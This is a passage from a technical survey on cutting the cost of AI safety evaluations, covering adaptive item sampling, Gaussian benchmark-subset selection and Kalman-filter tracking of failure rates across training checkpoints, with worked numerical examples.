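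The larger of those gains probably overstates FAQ's advantage, and the comparison with the best competing method is more reliable. The paper's uniform baseline includes each question independently with a fixed probability, then divides the number of passes by the planned number of tests instead of the actual number. For a model that passes half the questions, this gives twice the variance of an ordinary average.

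No safety study has past results from 2,200 models, but FAQ may not need that many. It clearly beat the other methods with 12% of the past results, about as many as 260 fully tested models would provide. With 0.1%, its advantage was small. On a benchmark with no past results, using what it had learned from another benchmark, FAQ did at best as well as random sampling with 1.32 times as many items.

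### BayesAME: trusting a prior from other models

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses past results in a way that does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. The method groups items into buckets, putting items together if every calibration model had the same result on them. For each bucket, it gives the target model's ability a normal prior centred on the calibration models' average score. The prior treats abilities on buckets with similar past results as correlated, so each new result also updates the estimates for related buckets. The method then chooses the item expected to most reduce uncertainty about the full score. It stops once the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a width set by the user.

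Because this rule always takes the best item, there are no selection probabilities to use as weights, and a wrong prior can bias the estimate. As a safeguard, when many items share a bucket, BayesAME draws items at random and corrects the estimate in a way similar to AIPW. With yes-or-no results, this safeguard was triggered on three of six benchmarks when the target models resembled the calibration models, and on four when the target models were stronger. It would presumably also be triggered on a safety benchmark where every past model had refused hundreds of the same requests.

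The table shows some of the results with yes-or-no scoring. The numbers combine the errors at all subset sizes, and lower is better.

| Benchmark and target models | Average of random items | AIPW, random items | BayesAME, random items | BayesAME, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, similar models | 76.5 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| GPQA, stronger models | 81.7 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| BBH, similar models | 50.4 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
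| BBH, stronger models | 52.6 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, similar models | 40.2 | 30.7 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, stronger models | 44.9 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from using past results to correct the estimate from a random sample, and AIPW does this almost as well. Choosing the items lowers the error by another 5% to 13% on GPQA and BBH. On MMLU-Pro the safeguard applied, so the full method also drew its items at random.

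Cordero Encinar and colleagues show that a prior can help even with stronger models, for which a plain regression on past scores had an error of 403 on GPQA. They conclude that their results overturn the scepticism of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt about beating a random sample, though Zhang and colleagues had themselves recommended AIPW. The measure Cordero Encinar and colleagues use gives most weight to subsets of around half the benchmark, so the table provides little evidence about a test of 50 items out of several thousand.

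BayesAME was much more accurate when it used the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of a pass or fail result. On MMLU-Pro with similar models, its error fell from 30.2 to 13.1. Most refusal tests can't supply these probabilities, which also limits DISCO.

### One sample, and the best of many models

An evaluator gets only one sample, and an unbiased estimate from it can still be far off. The standard error calculated from that sample may also be too small to show this. If the 15 plain requests in the 15/85 split all pass, their results show no variation, and the calculated standard error is about 0.5 points when the true one is 2.4.

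Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. They report that their 95% intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time in one part of the paper, and about 94% of the time after the first 100 labels in another. But resampling can only reuse failures already found in the run, so it would not give a warning in the example either.

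Wu and colleagues' intervals rely on an approximation that becomes accurate as the number of items grows. The researchers also calculated a simple bound that holds at any sample size, but with 1,200 items it only placed the pass rate within 157 percentage points of the estimate, which is useless.

Picking the lowest of several unbiased estimates introduces bias, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model that all have a true failure rate of 5.9%, each on its own sample with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 3.8%, which makes that version look safer than it is. The usual 95% interval around the lowest estimate will contain the true rate only 78% of the time, or 8% of the time with 100 versions.

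Testing all the versions on the same items reduces the problem, because part of the error then shifts every estimate in the same direction. If the errors correlate at 0.25, the lowest of ten estimates averages 4.0%. Adaptive methods such as FAQ can choose different items for each model, which weakens this protection. They can also add error if the evaluator stops testing any version that starts badly, because no later results can then correct for early bad luck.

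The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on a fresh random sample and report only the second result. This estimate is unbiased because the new results did not affect the choice. In the example, retesting takes 100 answers beyond the first 1,000. The developer could instead widen all ten intervals from 2.7 to 3.9 points on either side, which keeps the chance that any of them misses its true rate at about 5%. But the chosen version's estimate would still be too low.

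## Choosing whole benchmarks with a Gaussian model

Most safety evaluations use a suite of several benchmarks. Each benchmark needs its own set-up and often its own judge, so skipping a whole benchmark can save more work than skipping the same number of items spread over the suite. Evaluators run a few benchmarks on the target model and predict its scores on the others from how scores rose and fell together across the calibration models. They need only earlier models' benchmark scores, not their answers to individual items.

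### What one more benchmark is worth

Let $T$ be the aggregate risk metric for the whole suite, and let $z_j$ be the target model's true score on benchmark $j$. In a linear-Gaussian model, $T$ and the benchmark scores follow a joint normal distribution, and each measurement is a true score plus normally distributed noise. The evaluator estimates the means, variances and covariances from the calibration models. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the two are equal when both variances are 1.)

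Suppose the evaluator has measured a set $S$ of benchmarks and used the results to predict $T$ and $z_j$. Measuring benchmark $j$, with noise variance $r_j$, gives a result that differs from its prediction by some surprise. If the evaluator moves the estimate of $T$ by $g$ times that surprise, the remaining error variance is

$$\text{Var}(T\mid S) - 2g\,\text{Cov}(T, z_j\mid S) + g^2\big(\text{Var}(z_j\mid S) + r_j\big),$$

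where "$\mid S$" means "given the results for $S$". This is smallest when $g$ is the covariance divided by the bracket. Putting that value back in shows how much the measurement reduces the variance of $T$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(T, z_j\mid S)^2}{\text{Var}(z_j\mid S) + r_j}.$$

The evaluator can calculate $\Delta_j$ for every candidate before running any of them, because it does not depend on the result. After each measurement, all the remaining covariances change. For any two quantities $x$ and $y$, the evaluator subtracts

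$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x, z_j\mid S)\,\text{Cov}(y, z_j\mid S)}{\text{Var}(z_j\mid S)+r_j}.$$

In this example, $T$ and three benchmarks A, B and C all have variance 1, and there is no noise. A, B and C correlate with $T$ at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50. A and B correlate at 0.90, A and C at 0.20, and B and C at 0.15.

| Benchmark | Reduction if measured first | Covariance with $T$ after A | Variance after A | Reduction if measured second |
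|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

A is chosen first. B then adds almost nothing, because its covariance with $T$ falls to 0.75 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.03. On its own, C predicts $T$ much less well than B does, but it is chosen second because it overlaps little with A. Together, A and C leave 24% of the variance of $T$ unexplained. If models' aggregate scores typically differ by 5 points, the typical error falls to 3.0 points after A and 2.4 after C.

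Noise can change the first choice. If A has a noise variance of 1, its reduction drops to 0.64/2 = 0.32 and B is chosen first. A noise variance of 1 means the sampling error is as large as the typical difference between models. This would happen if models failed about 10% of A, with a spread of 5 points, and the evaluator ran only 36 of its items, chosen at random. With 360 items, the noise variance would be 0.1 and A would again be the first choice, by a narrow margin.

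The same calculation works on the safety abilities that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at roughly −0.72 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. If $T$ is the plain average of the three standardised abilities, knowing the HarmBench ability removes 72% of the variance in $T$. Adding OR-Bench-Hard removes another 18%, while adding SORRY-Bench instead would remove only 4%. An evaluator who ran two of the three would do best with OR-Bench-Hard and either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench.

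### Picking one benchmark at a time

There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Greedy selection avoids comparing them all by adding the subject with the largest gain at each step, which takes 275 calculations. Bowyer and colleagues treat choosing single items as the same kind of problem.

Greedy selection can miss the best set, but for some objectives there is a proven limit on how far it falls short. The main condition is that the objective is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a given benchmark never grows as the selection gets larger. If the objective is also zero when no benchmarks are selected and never falls when one is added, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a set of the same size.

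The variance reduction above is not submodular. In the example, B adds 0.0047 to it after A, but 0.0087 after A and C. The difference is tiny here, but with other correlations, a benchmark that seems useless alone can become valuable when combined with another. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply when an evaluator picks benchmarks greedily to estimate one aggregate.

### Accuracy about the rest or information about the chosen

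*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares four objectives for a slightly different task, predicting every unmeasured benchmark's score instead of one average. The predictor is the Gaussian conditional mean, which is each unmeasured benchmark's expected score given the measured scores. It is a linear regression whose coefficients come from the estimated correlations between benchmarks.

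The most direct objective is explained variance, which is the sum of the reductions given by the formula for $\Delta_j$ with each benchmark in turn as the target. If the estimated correlations were exact, maximising this sum would also maximise $R^2$, the share of variance that the predictions explain on the unmeasured benchmarks.

Choosing benchmarks by explained variance can give a different selection from the rule for a single aggregate. OR-Bench-Hard alone explains 52% of the variance of each of the other two safety benchmarks, but only 10% of the variance of the average of all three. A strict model scores high on two of the benchmarks and low on the third, so most of what OR-Bench-Hard measures cancels out in the average. An evaluator who reports only the average should use the single-aggregate rule, while one who reports each benchmark should use explained variance.

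The second objective, facility location, gives each benchmark credit only for its best single predictor among those selected:

$$F(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i\in S}\, \max(\rho_{ij}, 0),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$. Smola took this version from Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. It is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies.

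The formula counts negative correlations as zero, so OR-Bench-Hard would count as uninformative about HarmBench. Squared correlations worked about equally well on Smola's data and are the safer choice for a suite that tests both refusing and answering.

The other two objectives measure information and come from the problem of placing sensors. Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are as a group, so greedy selection adds the benchmark whose score is hardest to predict from those already selected. Suppose the example also contained a benchmark D that was unrelated to everything else. After selecting A, the entropy rule would choose D over C because D's remaining variance is 1 and C's is 0.96, even though measuring D would not help the evaluator estimate $T$.

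Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones, based on proportional reductions in uncertainty. Halving a remaining variance of 0.02 therefore counts as much as halving one of 0.8, although the first removes 0.01 of squared error and the second removes 0.4. The first benchmark chosen this way is the one that all the others together predict best, but it may predict the others poorly.

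Smola found a clear example in a table pooled from nine leaderboards. Selection by mutual information usually began with the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks appeared to explain 95% of that score's variance, but the score alone predicted them with an $R^2$ of only 0.17. Selection by explained variance usually began with the astronomy subject from MMLU, which reached 0.53.

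The entropy rule also tends to select corrupted benchmarks. Smola simulated leaked test questions by raising the scores of 30% of models on one benchmark by a fifth of its range. On a suite of text-embedding tasks, the entropy rule chose that benchmark among its first five in 90% of trials, because the false scores made it harder to predict. Explained variance and facility location never chose it among their first five.

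The first version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when only a few benchmarks were selected, but the current version withdraws that advice. Standardised benchmarks all have the same variance, so they tie exactly for entropy's first choice, and rounding errors had determined which one was selected. Smola now breaks the tie by explained variance and recommends facility location.

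### Results on eleven score tables

Smola compared the objectives on 11 tables of public scores. The main tests used 50 different splits of the models, each with a tenth as target models and the rest as calibration models. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than the calibration models' average, and a negative value means worse ones. The table shows the results for five selected benchmarks on the four main datasets.

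| Dataset | Models × benchmarks | Share of scores known | Explained variance | Facility location | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks (MTEB) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
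| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | −0.085 | 0.053 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

On MMLU, facility location chose the same five subjects in all 50 splits: professional psychology, miscellaneous questions, elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. These five predicted the rest slightly better than ten random subjects, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.911. Even an $R^2$ of 0.92 leaves a typical error of 28% of the spread between models. If that spread were 15 points on a subject, the predictions would typically be 4 points off.

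Across all 11 tables and selections of three, five and ten benchmarks, facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. The result against entropy was the same. Explained variance beat facility location in six comparisons, but by 0.005 at most. Facility location's advantage over random selection is less reliable. It was significant in 16 of 32 comparisons, and some of the tables share data.

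The choice of benchmarks matters most when the evaluator can run very few. On the embedding tasks, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 with one benchmark. With five, the difference was 0.023 and no longer significant.

*SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) also uses a table of scores to find a representative subset and predict held-out models' scores from it. It applies this method to HELM, MMLU and BigBenchLite. Like nearly all of Smola's tables, these suites mainly measure capabilities, so the results don't show that five safety benchmarks could stand in for fifty.

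### When the correlations are wrong

Benchmark selection can fail badly even when the Gaussian model predicts that it will work. On BenchPress, a collection of scores from papers, model cards and leaderboards, the estimated correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.756 for five benchmarks chosen by explained variance, but the actual $R^2$ was −0.085. On MMLU, the expected and actual values were 0.921 and 0.920.

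Some target models lacked scores on the selected benchmarks, which accounts for 0.185 of the gap on BenchPress. The rest is mostly error in the correlations. If BenchPress's missing scores were spread evenly, any two of its benchmarks would share scores for only about nine models. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.87.

Selection then makes the errors worse by favouring benchmarks whose estimates happen to be too high. Suppose 48 candidate benchmarks have no real correlation with the target, and the evaluator estimates each correlation from nine models. The strongest estimate will typically be about 0.77 in size and appear to explain 60% of the variance. A developer who picks the best of many model versions faces the same winner's curse.

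The way the evaluator handles missing data also matters. Smola's standard method for sparse tables alternates between estimating the missing scores from the correlations and the correlations from the completed scores. On BenchPress, calculating each correlation only from models with scores on both benchmarks instead raised the $R^2$ of selection by explained variance from −0.085 to 0.301. But the $R^2$ of random selection also rose, to 0.230, and even then facility location did not significantly beat random selection.

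The number of calibration models needed depends on the data. With a random tenth of the models for calibration, the $R^2$ of facility location on MMLU barely changed, from 0.919 to 0.918. On the pooled leaderboards, a tenth is only 12 models, and the $R^2$ fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as for random selection. An evaluator can check for this problem without running anything new by holding out some calibration models and comparing the expected $R^2$ with the $R^2$ achieved on them.

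Estimating the correlations should be easier for the safety suite of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which has complete results for 134 models on eight benchmarks. With 134 models, an estimated correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.06. But there is less to gain from skipping benchmarks when there are only eight.

Yao and colleagues also propose a method that needs no scores. They represent each prompt by a text embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measure how much the embeddings of two benchmarks overlap. Their greedy order starts with MMLU and puts near-duplicates of earlier choices late, so the 2025 AIME mathematics contest comes eighth and the 2024 contest thirty-fourth. This method could help with new benchmarks that few models have taken. It is riskier for safety tests, because the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard resemble harmful ones, but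 models' scores on the two kinds of request move in opposite directions.

### How BenchPress can look accurate

Zeng and Papailiopoulos seem to reach the opposite conclusion about BenchPress. The five benchmarks they chose gave a median error of 3.93 points, clearly better than randomly chosen ones. They used a later edition with 133 benchmarks, while Smola's had 49, and the two studies also measured success differently.

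Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert each percentage $s$ to its logit, $\log(s/(100-s))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Their predictor adds up an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark, and a correction based on two hidden numbers per model. They choose benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one that gives the lowest error. The first five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. When they choose only from benchmarks that need little computation, the error is 4.55 points.

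However, they chose these benchmarks using the same scores on which they measured the error, and they warn that the result does not estimate accuracy on new models. They also count each measured benchmark as a prediction with no error, which lowers the median error. The size of the worst errors doesn't affect this median, but it strongly affects $R^2$, which uses squared errors.

Their test on newly released models is better evidence. For each of 27 models, they used only models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure is too low because revealed scores count as perfect predictions. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median is the third-smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted.

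Errors of about 5 points are small enough for deciding which benchmarks to run, but too large for telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. When two models' scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time. With no minimum gap, the predictions ranked them correctly 84% of the time.

The evidence that two numbers describe a model is also limited. The finding that two factors explain over 90% of the variation comes from small blocks of the table with no missing scores, such as 13 benchmarks on six models. Six models can vary in at most five independent ways, so two factors will often capture most of the variation. Smola needed two factors to reach 90% on MMLU, but six on the embedding tasks and eight on the pooled leaderboards. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that two factors gave the lowest error when predicting hidden scores, but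 so much data is missing that further factors may exist and still be too hard to estimate.

The most useful part of their study for an evaluator may be its estimate of which predictions to trust. They trained a small model to predict the size of each error from how much several prediction methods disagree and how much data exists on similar models and benchmarks. Among the 20% of predictions with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 1.83 points, compared with 4.63 across all predictions. An evaluator could rely on predictions like these and run the other benchmarks.

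### Later models

Smola also calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones. The table shows the $R^2$ with five benchmarks.

| Dataset | Older models | Newer models | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.382 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.647 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, split at January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.655 |
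| Epoch AI, split at January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.627 | 0.511 |

These $R^2$ values can make the predictions look more useful than they are, because they compare the method's errors with those from predicting the older models' average for every new model. Suppose every new model scores about 10 points above that average, and the method predicts a score exactly 10 points above it for all of them. Its $R^2$ is then high, even though its predictions don't distinguish between the new models.

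Smola therefore also measured errors against the new models' own average. On HELM Lite, the $R^2$ of facility location dropped from 0.718 to 0.371. On Epoch AI's data, it dropped from 0.635 to −0.963, which means its squared error was almost twice that of predicting the new models' average for every new model. No other method scored above zero on that data. Detecting the general rise still helps an evaluator estimate one model's score, but it doesn't help a developer choose between new models.

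Models from unfamiliar families can also be hard to predict. On the embedding tasks, $R^2$ averaged 0.62 when a whole family was missing from calibration, with 0.32 for one developer and 0.87 for another.

A new kind of benchmark is a more serious problem for safety testing. Smola left out groups of related benchmarks and selected five from the rest without using results from the missing group. Benchmarks selected by facility location predicted the missing group significantly better than randomly selected ones on only two of six datasets, both made up mainly of MMLU subjects. An evaluator therefore shouldn't expect benchmarks chosen to predict capability scores to also predict safety scores. Including the missing group's past results in the selection objective helped significantly on four of the six datasets, even though those benchmarks still weren't run on the new model.

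### Benchmarks with different costs

MMLU subjects contain between 100 and 1,534 questions, so a test of five subjects can be short or long. When the total number of questions is limited, Smola divides each benchmark's gain by its number of questions and repeatedly adds the benchmark with the highest ratio that still fits. If a single benchmark within the limit scores better than the whole set, the method returns that benchmark instead. With facility location, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 32% of the best possible value, half the usual guarantee.

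With 1% of MMLU's questions, about 140, facility location had an $R^2$ of 0.836 when it accounted for the number of questions in each subject and 0.373 when it did not. Random selection reached 0.707. Taking the shortest subjects first did slightly better than facility location at budgets of 2% to 5%. When Smola added a fixed set-up overhead for each benchmark, running many short ones usually became the worse choice.

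Testing a model on a few whole benchmarks can also work better than testing it on the same number of questions sampled across all benchmarks. Smola compared the two methods on a table with 62 benchmarks. From 800 questions per model upwards, whole benchmarks chosen by cost gave a significantly higher $R^2$. This result concerns the accuracy of all 62 separate scores. For a single average over all the items, a random sample of items still gives an unbiased estimate, while an estimate from a few whole benchmarks may be biased.

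### What needs a normal distribution

Benchmark scores are not normally distributed. Smola's tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects and all 56 embedding tasks. Much of the method still works, because it needs only correct means and covariances. The Gaussian conditional mean is still the best linear prediction, and $\Delta_j$ is still the amount by which a measurement reduces that prediction's average squared error. The link between explained variance and expected $R^2$ also holds.

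A curved relation could predict the score better than a linear one, which cannot happen if the scores are jointly normal. The remaining variance may also depend on the measured results, but the formula gives every model the same value. For example, a model that passes nearly everything on the measured benchmarks might have very predictable scores on the others. The formulas for entropy and mutual information also depend on normality, as does any statement about how likely the score is to exceed a limit.

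Assuming a normal distribution can make an interval much narrower. In the first example, the typical error after running A and C was 2.4 points. If the error is normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 4.8 points on either side of the estimate. If the evaluator knows only the error's mean and variance, the interval has to extend 10.9 points on either side to guarantee 95% coverage by Chebyshev's inequality.

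Real errors usually lie between these two cases. A score averaged over hundreds of items is much closer to normally distributed than a single yes-or-no answer, and evaluators can measure the errors on held-out models instead of assuming their shape. If evaluators repeat the selection for each new version of a model, the covariances must also account for how much the scores may have changed since the last test.

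## Tracking a risk score across model versions with a Kalman filter

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may want to know how unsafe each one is. Running the whole benchmark every time may take too long, so the developer might instead test each checkpoint on a new random sample of 100 items. At a failure rate of 10%, such a test has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which can hide a real change. Results from earlier checkpoints can help because training usually changes a model gradually, but they go out of date as training continues. A Kalman filter calculates how much weight to give the old and new results.

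### One update, step by step

The state equation describes how the failure rate changes from one checkpoint to the next:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the true failure rate of checkpoint $t$ on the full benchmark, and $w_t$ is a random change with mean zero and variance $q$, the drift variance. The measurement equation describes the test:

$$y_t = x_t + v_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the failure rate on the small test and $v_t$ is its error, with mean zero and variance $r$. The changes and errors all follow normal distributions and are independent of one another.

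After each test, the developer keeps an estimate $m$ and its variance $P$. The predict step carries both forward to the next checkpoint:

$$m_t^- = m_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = P_{t-1} + q.$$

The minus sign marks values from before the new test. The estimate stays the same but becomes less certain, because the model may have changed. The update step then brings in the new result:

$$K_t = \frac{P_t^-}{P_t^- + r}, \qquad m_t = m_t^- + K_t\,(y_t - m_t^-), \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)\,P_t^-.$$

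The gain $K_t$ sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the new result.

Suppose the last estimate was 10% with a variance of 0.0009 (a standard deviation of 3 points). The failure rate typically changes by 2 points between checkpoints, so $q$ is 0.0004 and the predicted variance is 0.0013. The new checkpoint fails 16 of 100 items, and the noise variance is 0.0009. The gain is 0.0013/0.0022 = 0.59, so the new estimate is 0.10 + 0.59 × 0.06, or about 13.5%. Its variance is 0.41 × 0.0013 = 0.00053, a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

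If the developer continues in this way, the variance settles at the level where each test removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, give a general formula for this level. In the simple case here it reduces to

$$P^2 + qP - qr = 0.$$

With the numbers above, the standard deviation settles at 2.1 points and the gain at 0.48. A single random sample would need about 208 items to be this precise, so using the earlier results reduces the error about as much as doubling the size of each test. Testing more checkpoints doesn't reduce the error further, because old results keep going out of date.

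### When the assumed drift is too small

A developer who underestimates the drift gives old results too much weight. Suppose retraining raises the true failure rate from 10% to 20%. The table shows the average estimate afterwards for a developer who assumed a typical change of 2 points per checkpoint, as above, and for one who assumed 0.5 points, which lowers the gain to 0.15.

| Tests since the jump | Estimate, 2-point drift assumed | Estimate, 0.5-point drift assumed |
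|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 18.1% |

If the developer investigates whenever the estimate passes 15%, the investigation starts after two tests with the larger drift and after five with the smaller one. With the smaller drift, the calculated standard deviation stays at 1.2 points even when the estimate is 8.5 points too low. Overestimating the drift is safer than underestimating it because, at worst, the earlier tests get almost no weight and the estimate is about as accurate as the latest test alone.

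Comparing each test result with the filter's prediction can reveal the problem. If the filter's assumptions are right, the gap between result and prediction has variance $P_t^- + r$. With the smaller drift, the gap's standard deviation is 3.3 points, so a gap of 10 points or more should occur by chance in only about 0.2% of tests. The developer also usually knows when the model was retrained and can raise the drift variance for that step alone. Allowing for a typical change of 10 points raises the gain to 0.92, and a first result of 20% then moves the estimate to 19.2%.

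Small tests give a poor estimate of the drift variance $q$. The difference between two successive results has variance $q + 2r$, which is 0.0022 in the example, and most of this is test noise. With 20 such differences, the estimate of $q$ would have a standard error of about 0.0008, twice the true value of $q$. A few full benchmark runs on past checkpoints would give a much better estimate.

Banerjee and Raju prove an upper limit on the average time a filter takes to detect a lasting rise in risk. However, their proof assumes that the filter uses the correct new long-run level from the moment of the change, so it doesn't cover a jump that nobody knew about. The proof also requires a large jump. If each checkpoint keeps 90% of its distance from the long-run level, and the drift and noise are the same as in the worked update, the limit applies only when the new level is more than 14 points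 above the alarm threshold.

### Planning the tests in advance

The formulas for $K_t$ and $P_t$ contain the drift and noise variances but not the test result, so results of 16% and 6% would leave the developer equally uncertain. This holds for any linear-Gaussian model with known dynamics and noise, and Banerjee and Raju state this as a theorem.

The developer can therefore compare test plans before running any of them. Suppose there are five more checkpoints, a budget of 500 items, and the same starting values as before. Testing each checkpoint on 100 items leaves a standard deviation of 2.1 points at the fifth. Testing the first four on 50 items each and the fifth on 300 reduces that to 1.5 points, but raises the standard deviation at the first four from 2.1–2.3 points to 2.6–2.7. The uneven plan is better if only the fifth checkpoint might be released.

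Changing the testing plan in response to results can't reduce the variance below that of the best fixed plan. In adaptive testing with IRT, by contrast, the most informative item depends on the model's answers so far. But a developer may care about a decision rather than the variance. If the release limit is 15%, the developer has more reason to keep testing when the estimate is 14% than when it is 3%, even if both estimates are equally uncertain.

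The property also depends on knowing $q$ and $r$ beforehand. If the developer revises the drift after a surprising result, the later variances change too. With yes-or-no items, the noise depends on the failure rate, so a fixed plan is only approximately right.

### Choosing among several tests

A developer may want to track several quantities at once, such as failure rates on different kinds of request. Chamon, Pappas and Ribeiro (2019), in *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection*, study this problem for physical sensors. Their model replaces the single failure rate with a list of hidden quantities $x_t$:

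$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_{u,t} = H_u x_t + v_{u,t}.$$

The matrix $F$ describes how the quantities carry over and affect one another, and $H_u$ describes how the result of test $u$ depends on them. If the developer runs the tests in a set $S$, the covariance matrix after the update satisfies

$$P_t^{-1} = \left(F P_{t-1} F^\top + Q\right)^{-1} + \sum_{u \in S} H_u^\top R_u^{-1} H_u,$$

where $Q$ is the covariance of the drift and $R_u$ the noise covariance of test $u$. Each test adds its own term to the inverse covariance, and none of the terms contains a result.

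Suppose a developer tracks the average of two unrelated failure rates, A and B, but can run only one 100-item test per checkpoint. Both rates start with a variance of 0.0009, which is also the noise variance of each test. A's drift variance is 0.0004 and B's is 0.0001. At each checkpoint, the developer applies the one-step variance-reduction formula used for choosing benchmarks, which here selects whichever rate is less certain. The order is A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, A, B. A is tested more often because it changes faster, but B's uncertainty grows while it goes untested and eventually exceeds A's. The developer can work out this schedule before running the first test.

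Picking the best test at each step is again greedy selection. Chamon and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing one set of sensors greedily and using it at every time step. The greedy set achieves at least a fraction $1 - e^{-\alpha}$ of the reduction in mean squared error that the best set of the same size achieves. The value of $\alpha$ is at least the smallest variance of any combination of the hidden quantities after using every sensor, divided by the largest variance of any combination before using any sensor.

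When measurement noise is much larger than drift, $\alpha$ can approach 1 and the guarantee approaches 63%, as for submodular objectives. For a single checkpoint and several unrelated failure rates with the variances from the worked update, $\alpha$ is 0.41 and the guarantee is 34%. The guarantee would be 58% with 10 items per test and 6% with 1,000. More precise tests therefore weaken the guarantee, but they don't make the greedy choice worse. When the rates are unrelated and each has its own test of the same size, the greedy choice is optimal.

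Greedy selection also does better than its guarantee in less simple cases. When Chamon and colleagues simulated 1,000 random systems with ten sensors each and chose four sensors greedily, they found the best possible set in over 96% of the systems. Minimising the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, a common substitute objective related to entropy, gave a mean squared error up to 13% higher than minimising that error directly.

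Random selection has a guarantee of a different kind. Calle and Bopardikar (2021), in *Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Randomized Sensor Selection in Kalman Filtering*, draw sensors independently from a fixed list, so the same one can come up more than once. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the filter's long-run error covariance lies between two limits. These limits are the covariances that would result if the selected sensors provided $1+\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$ times the expected information. With $n$ draws, $d$ hidden quantities and a failure probability $\delta$,

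$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{4\rho}{n}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}}.$$

The number $\rho$ is larger when some sensors are much more informative than the average. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1.

This takes many draws, because $\rho$ can't be smaller than $d$ if each sensor returns one number and together they measure all the hidden quantities. With three hidden quantities and 90% confidence, the theorem needs at least 50 draws to apply, and 197 to guarantee half the expected information. It is therefore little help in choosing three benchmarks out of eight. It fits the problem of choosing individual items better, but running the same item twice rarely gives two independent measurements, since a model at temperature zero will usually repeat its answer.

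Calle and Bopardikar also calculate which sampling probabilities give the best upper limit. In simulations with three hidden quantities and 200 candidate sensors, these probabilities gave lower errors than uniform sampling, and lower average errors than a greedy rule that could pick the same sensor repeatedly. Both sensor-selection papers assume that the noise variances are known and that errors are independent over time, which is often untrue of safety tests.

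### Errors that every test shares

A flawed judge can make the same mistakes at every checkpoint. The judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of unsafe answers but flags 5% of safe ones, makes a true failure rate of 10% appear to be 13.5%, and the filter's estimate settles at 13.5% as well. The estimate's calculated standard deviation is still about 2 points, because the measurement equation has no term for the judge's bias.

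Running more items doesn't reduce the judge's bias. If that bias has a typical size of 2 points, the total error of one test is 3.6 points with 100 items, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 10,000. A developer who ignored the bias would calculate an error of only 0.3 points for the largest test.

The developer can add the bias $b$ to the model as another hidden quantity, so that

$$y_t = x_t + b + v_t.$$

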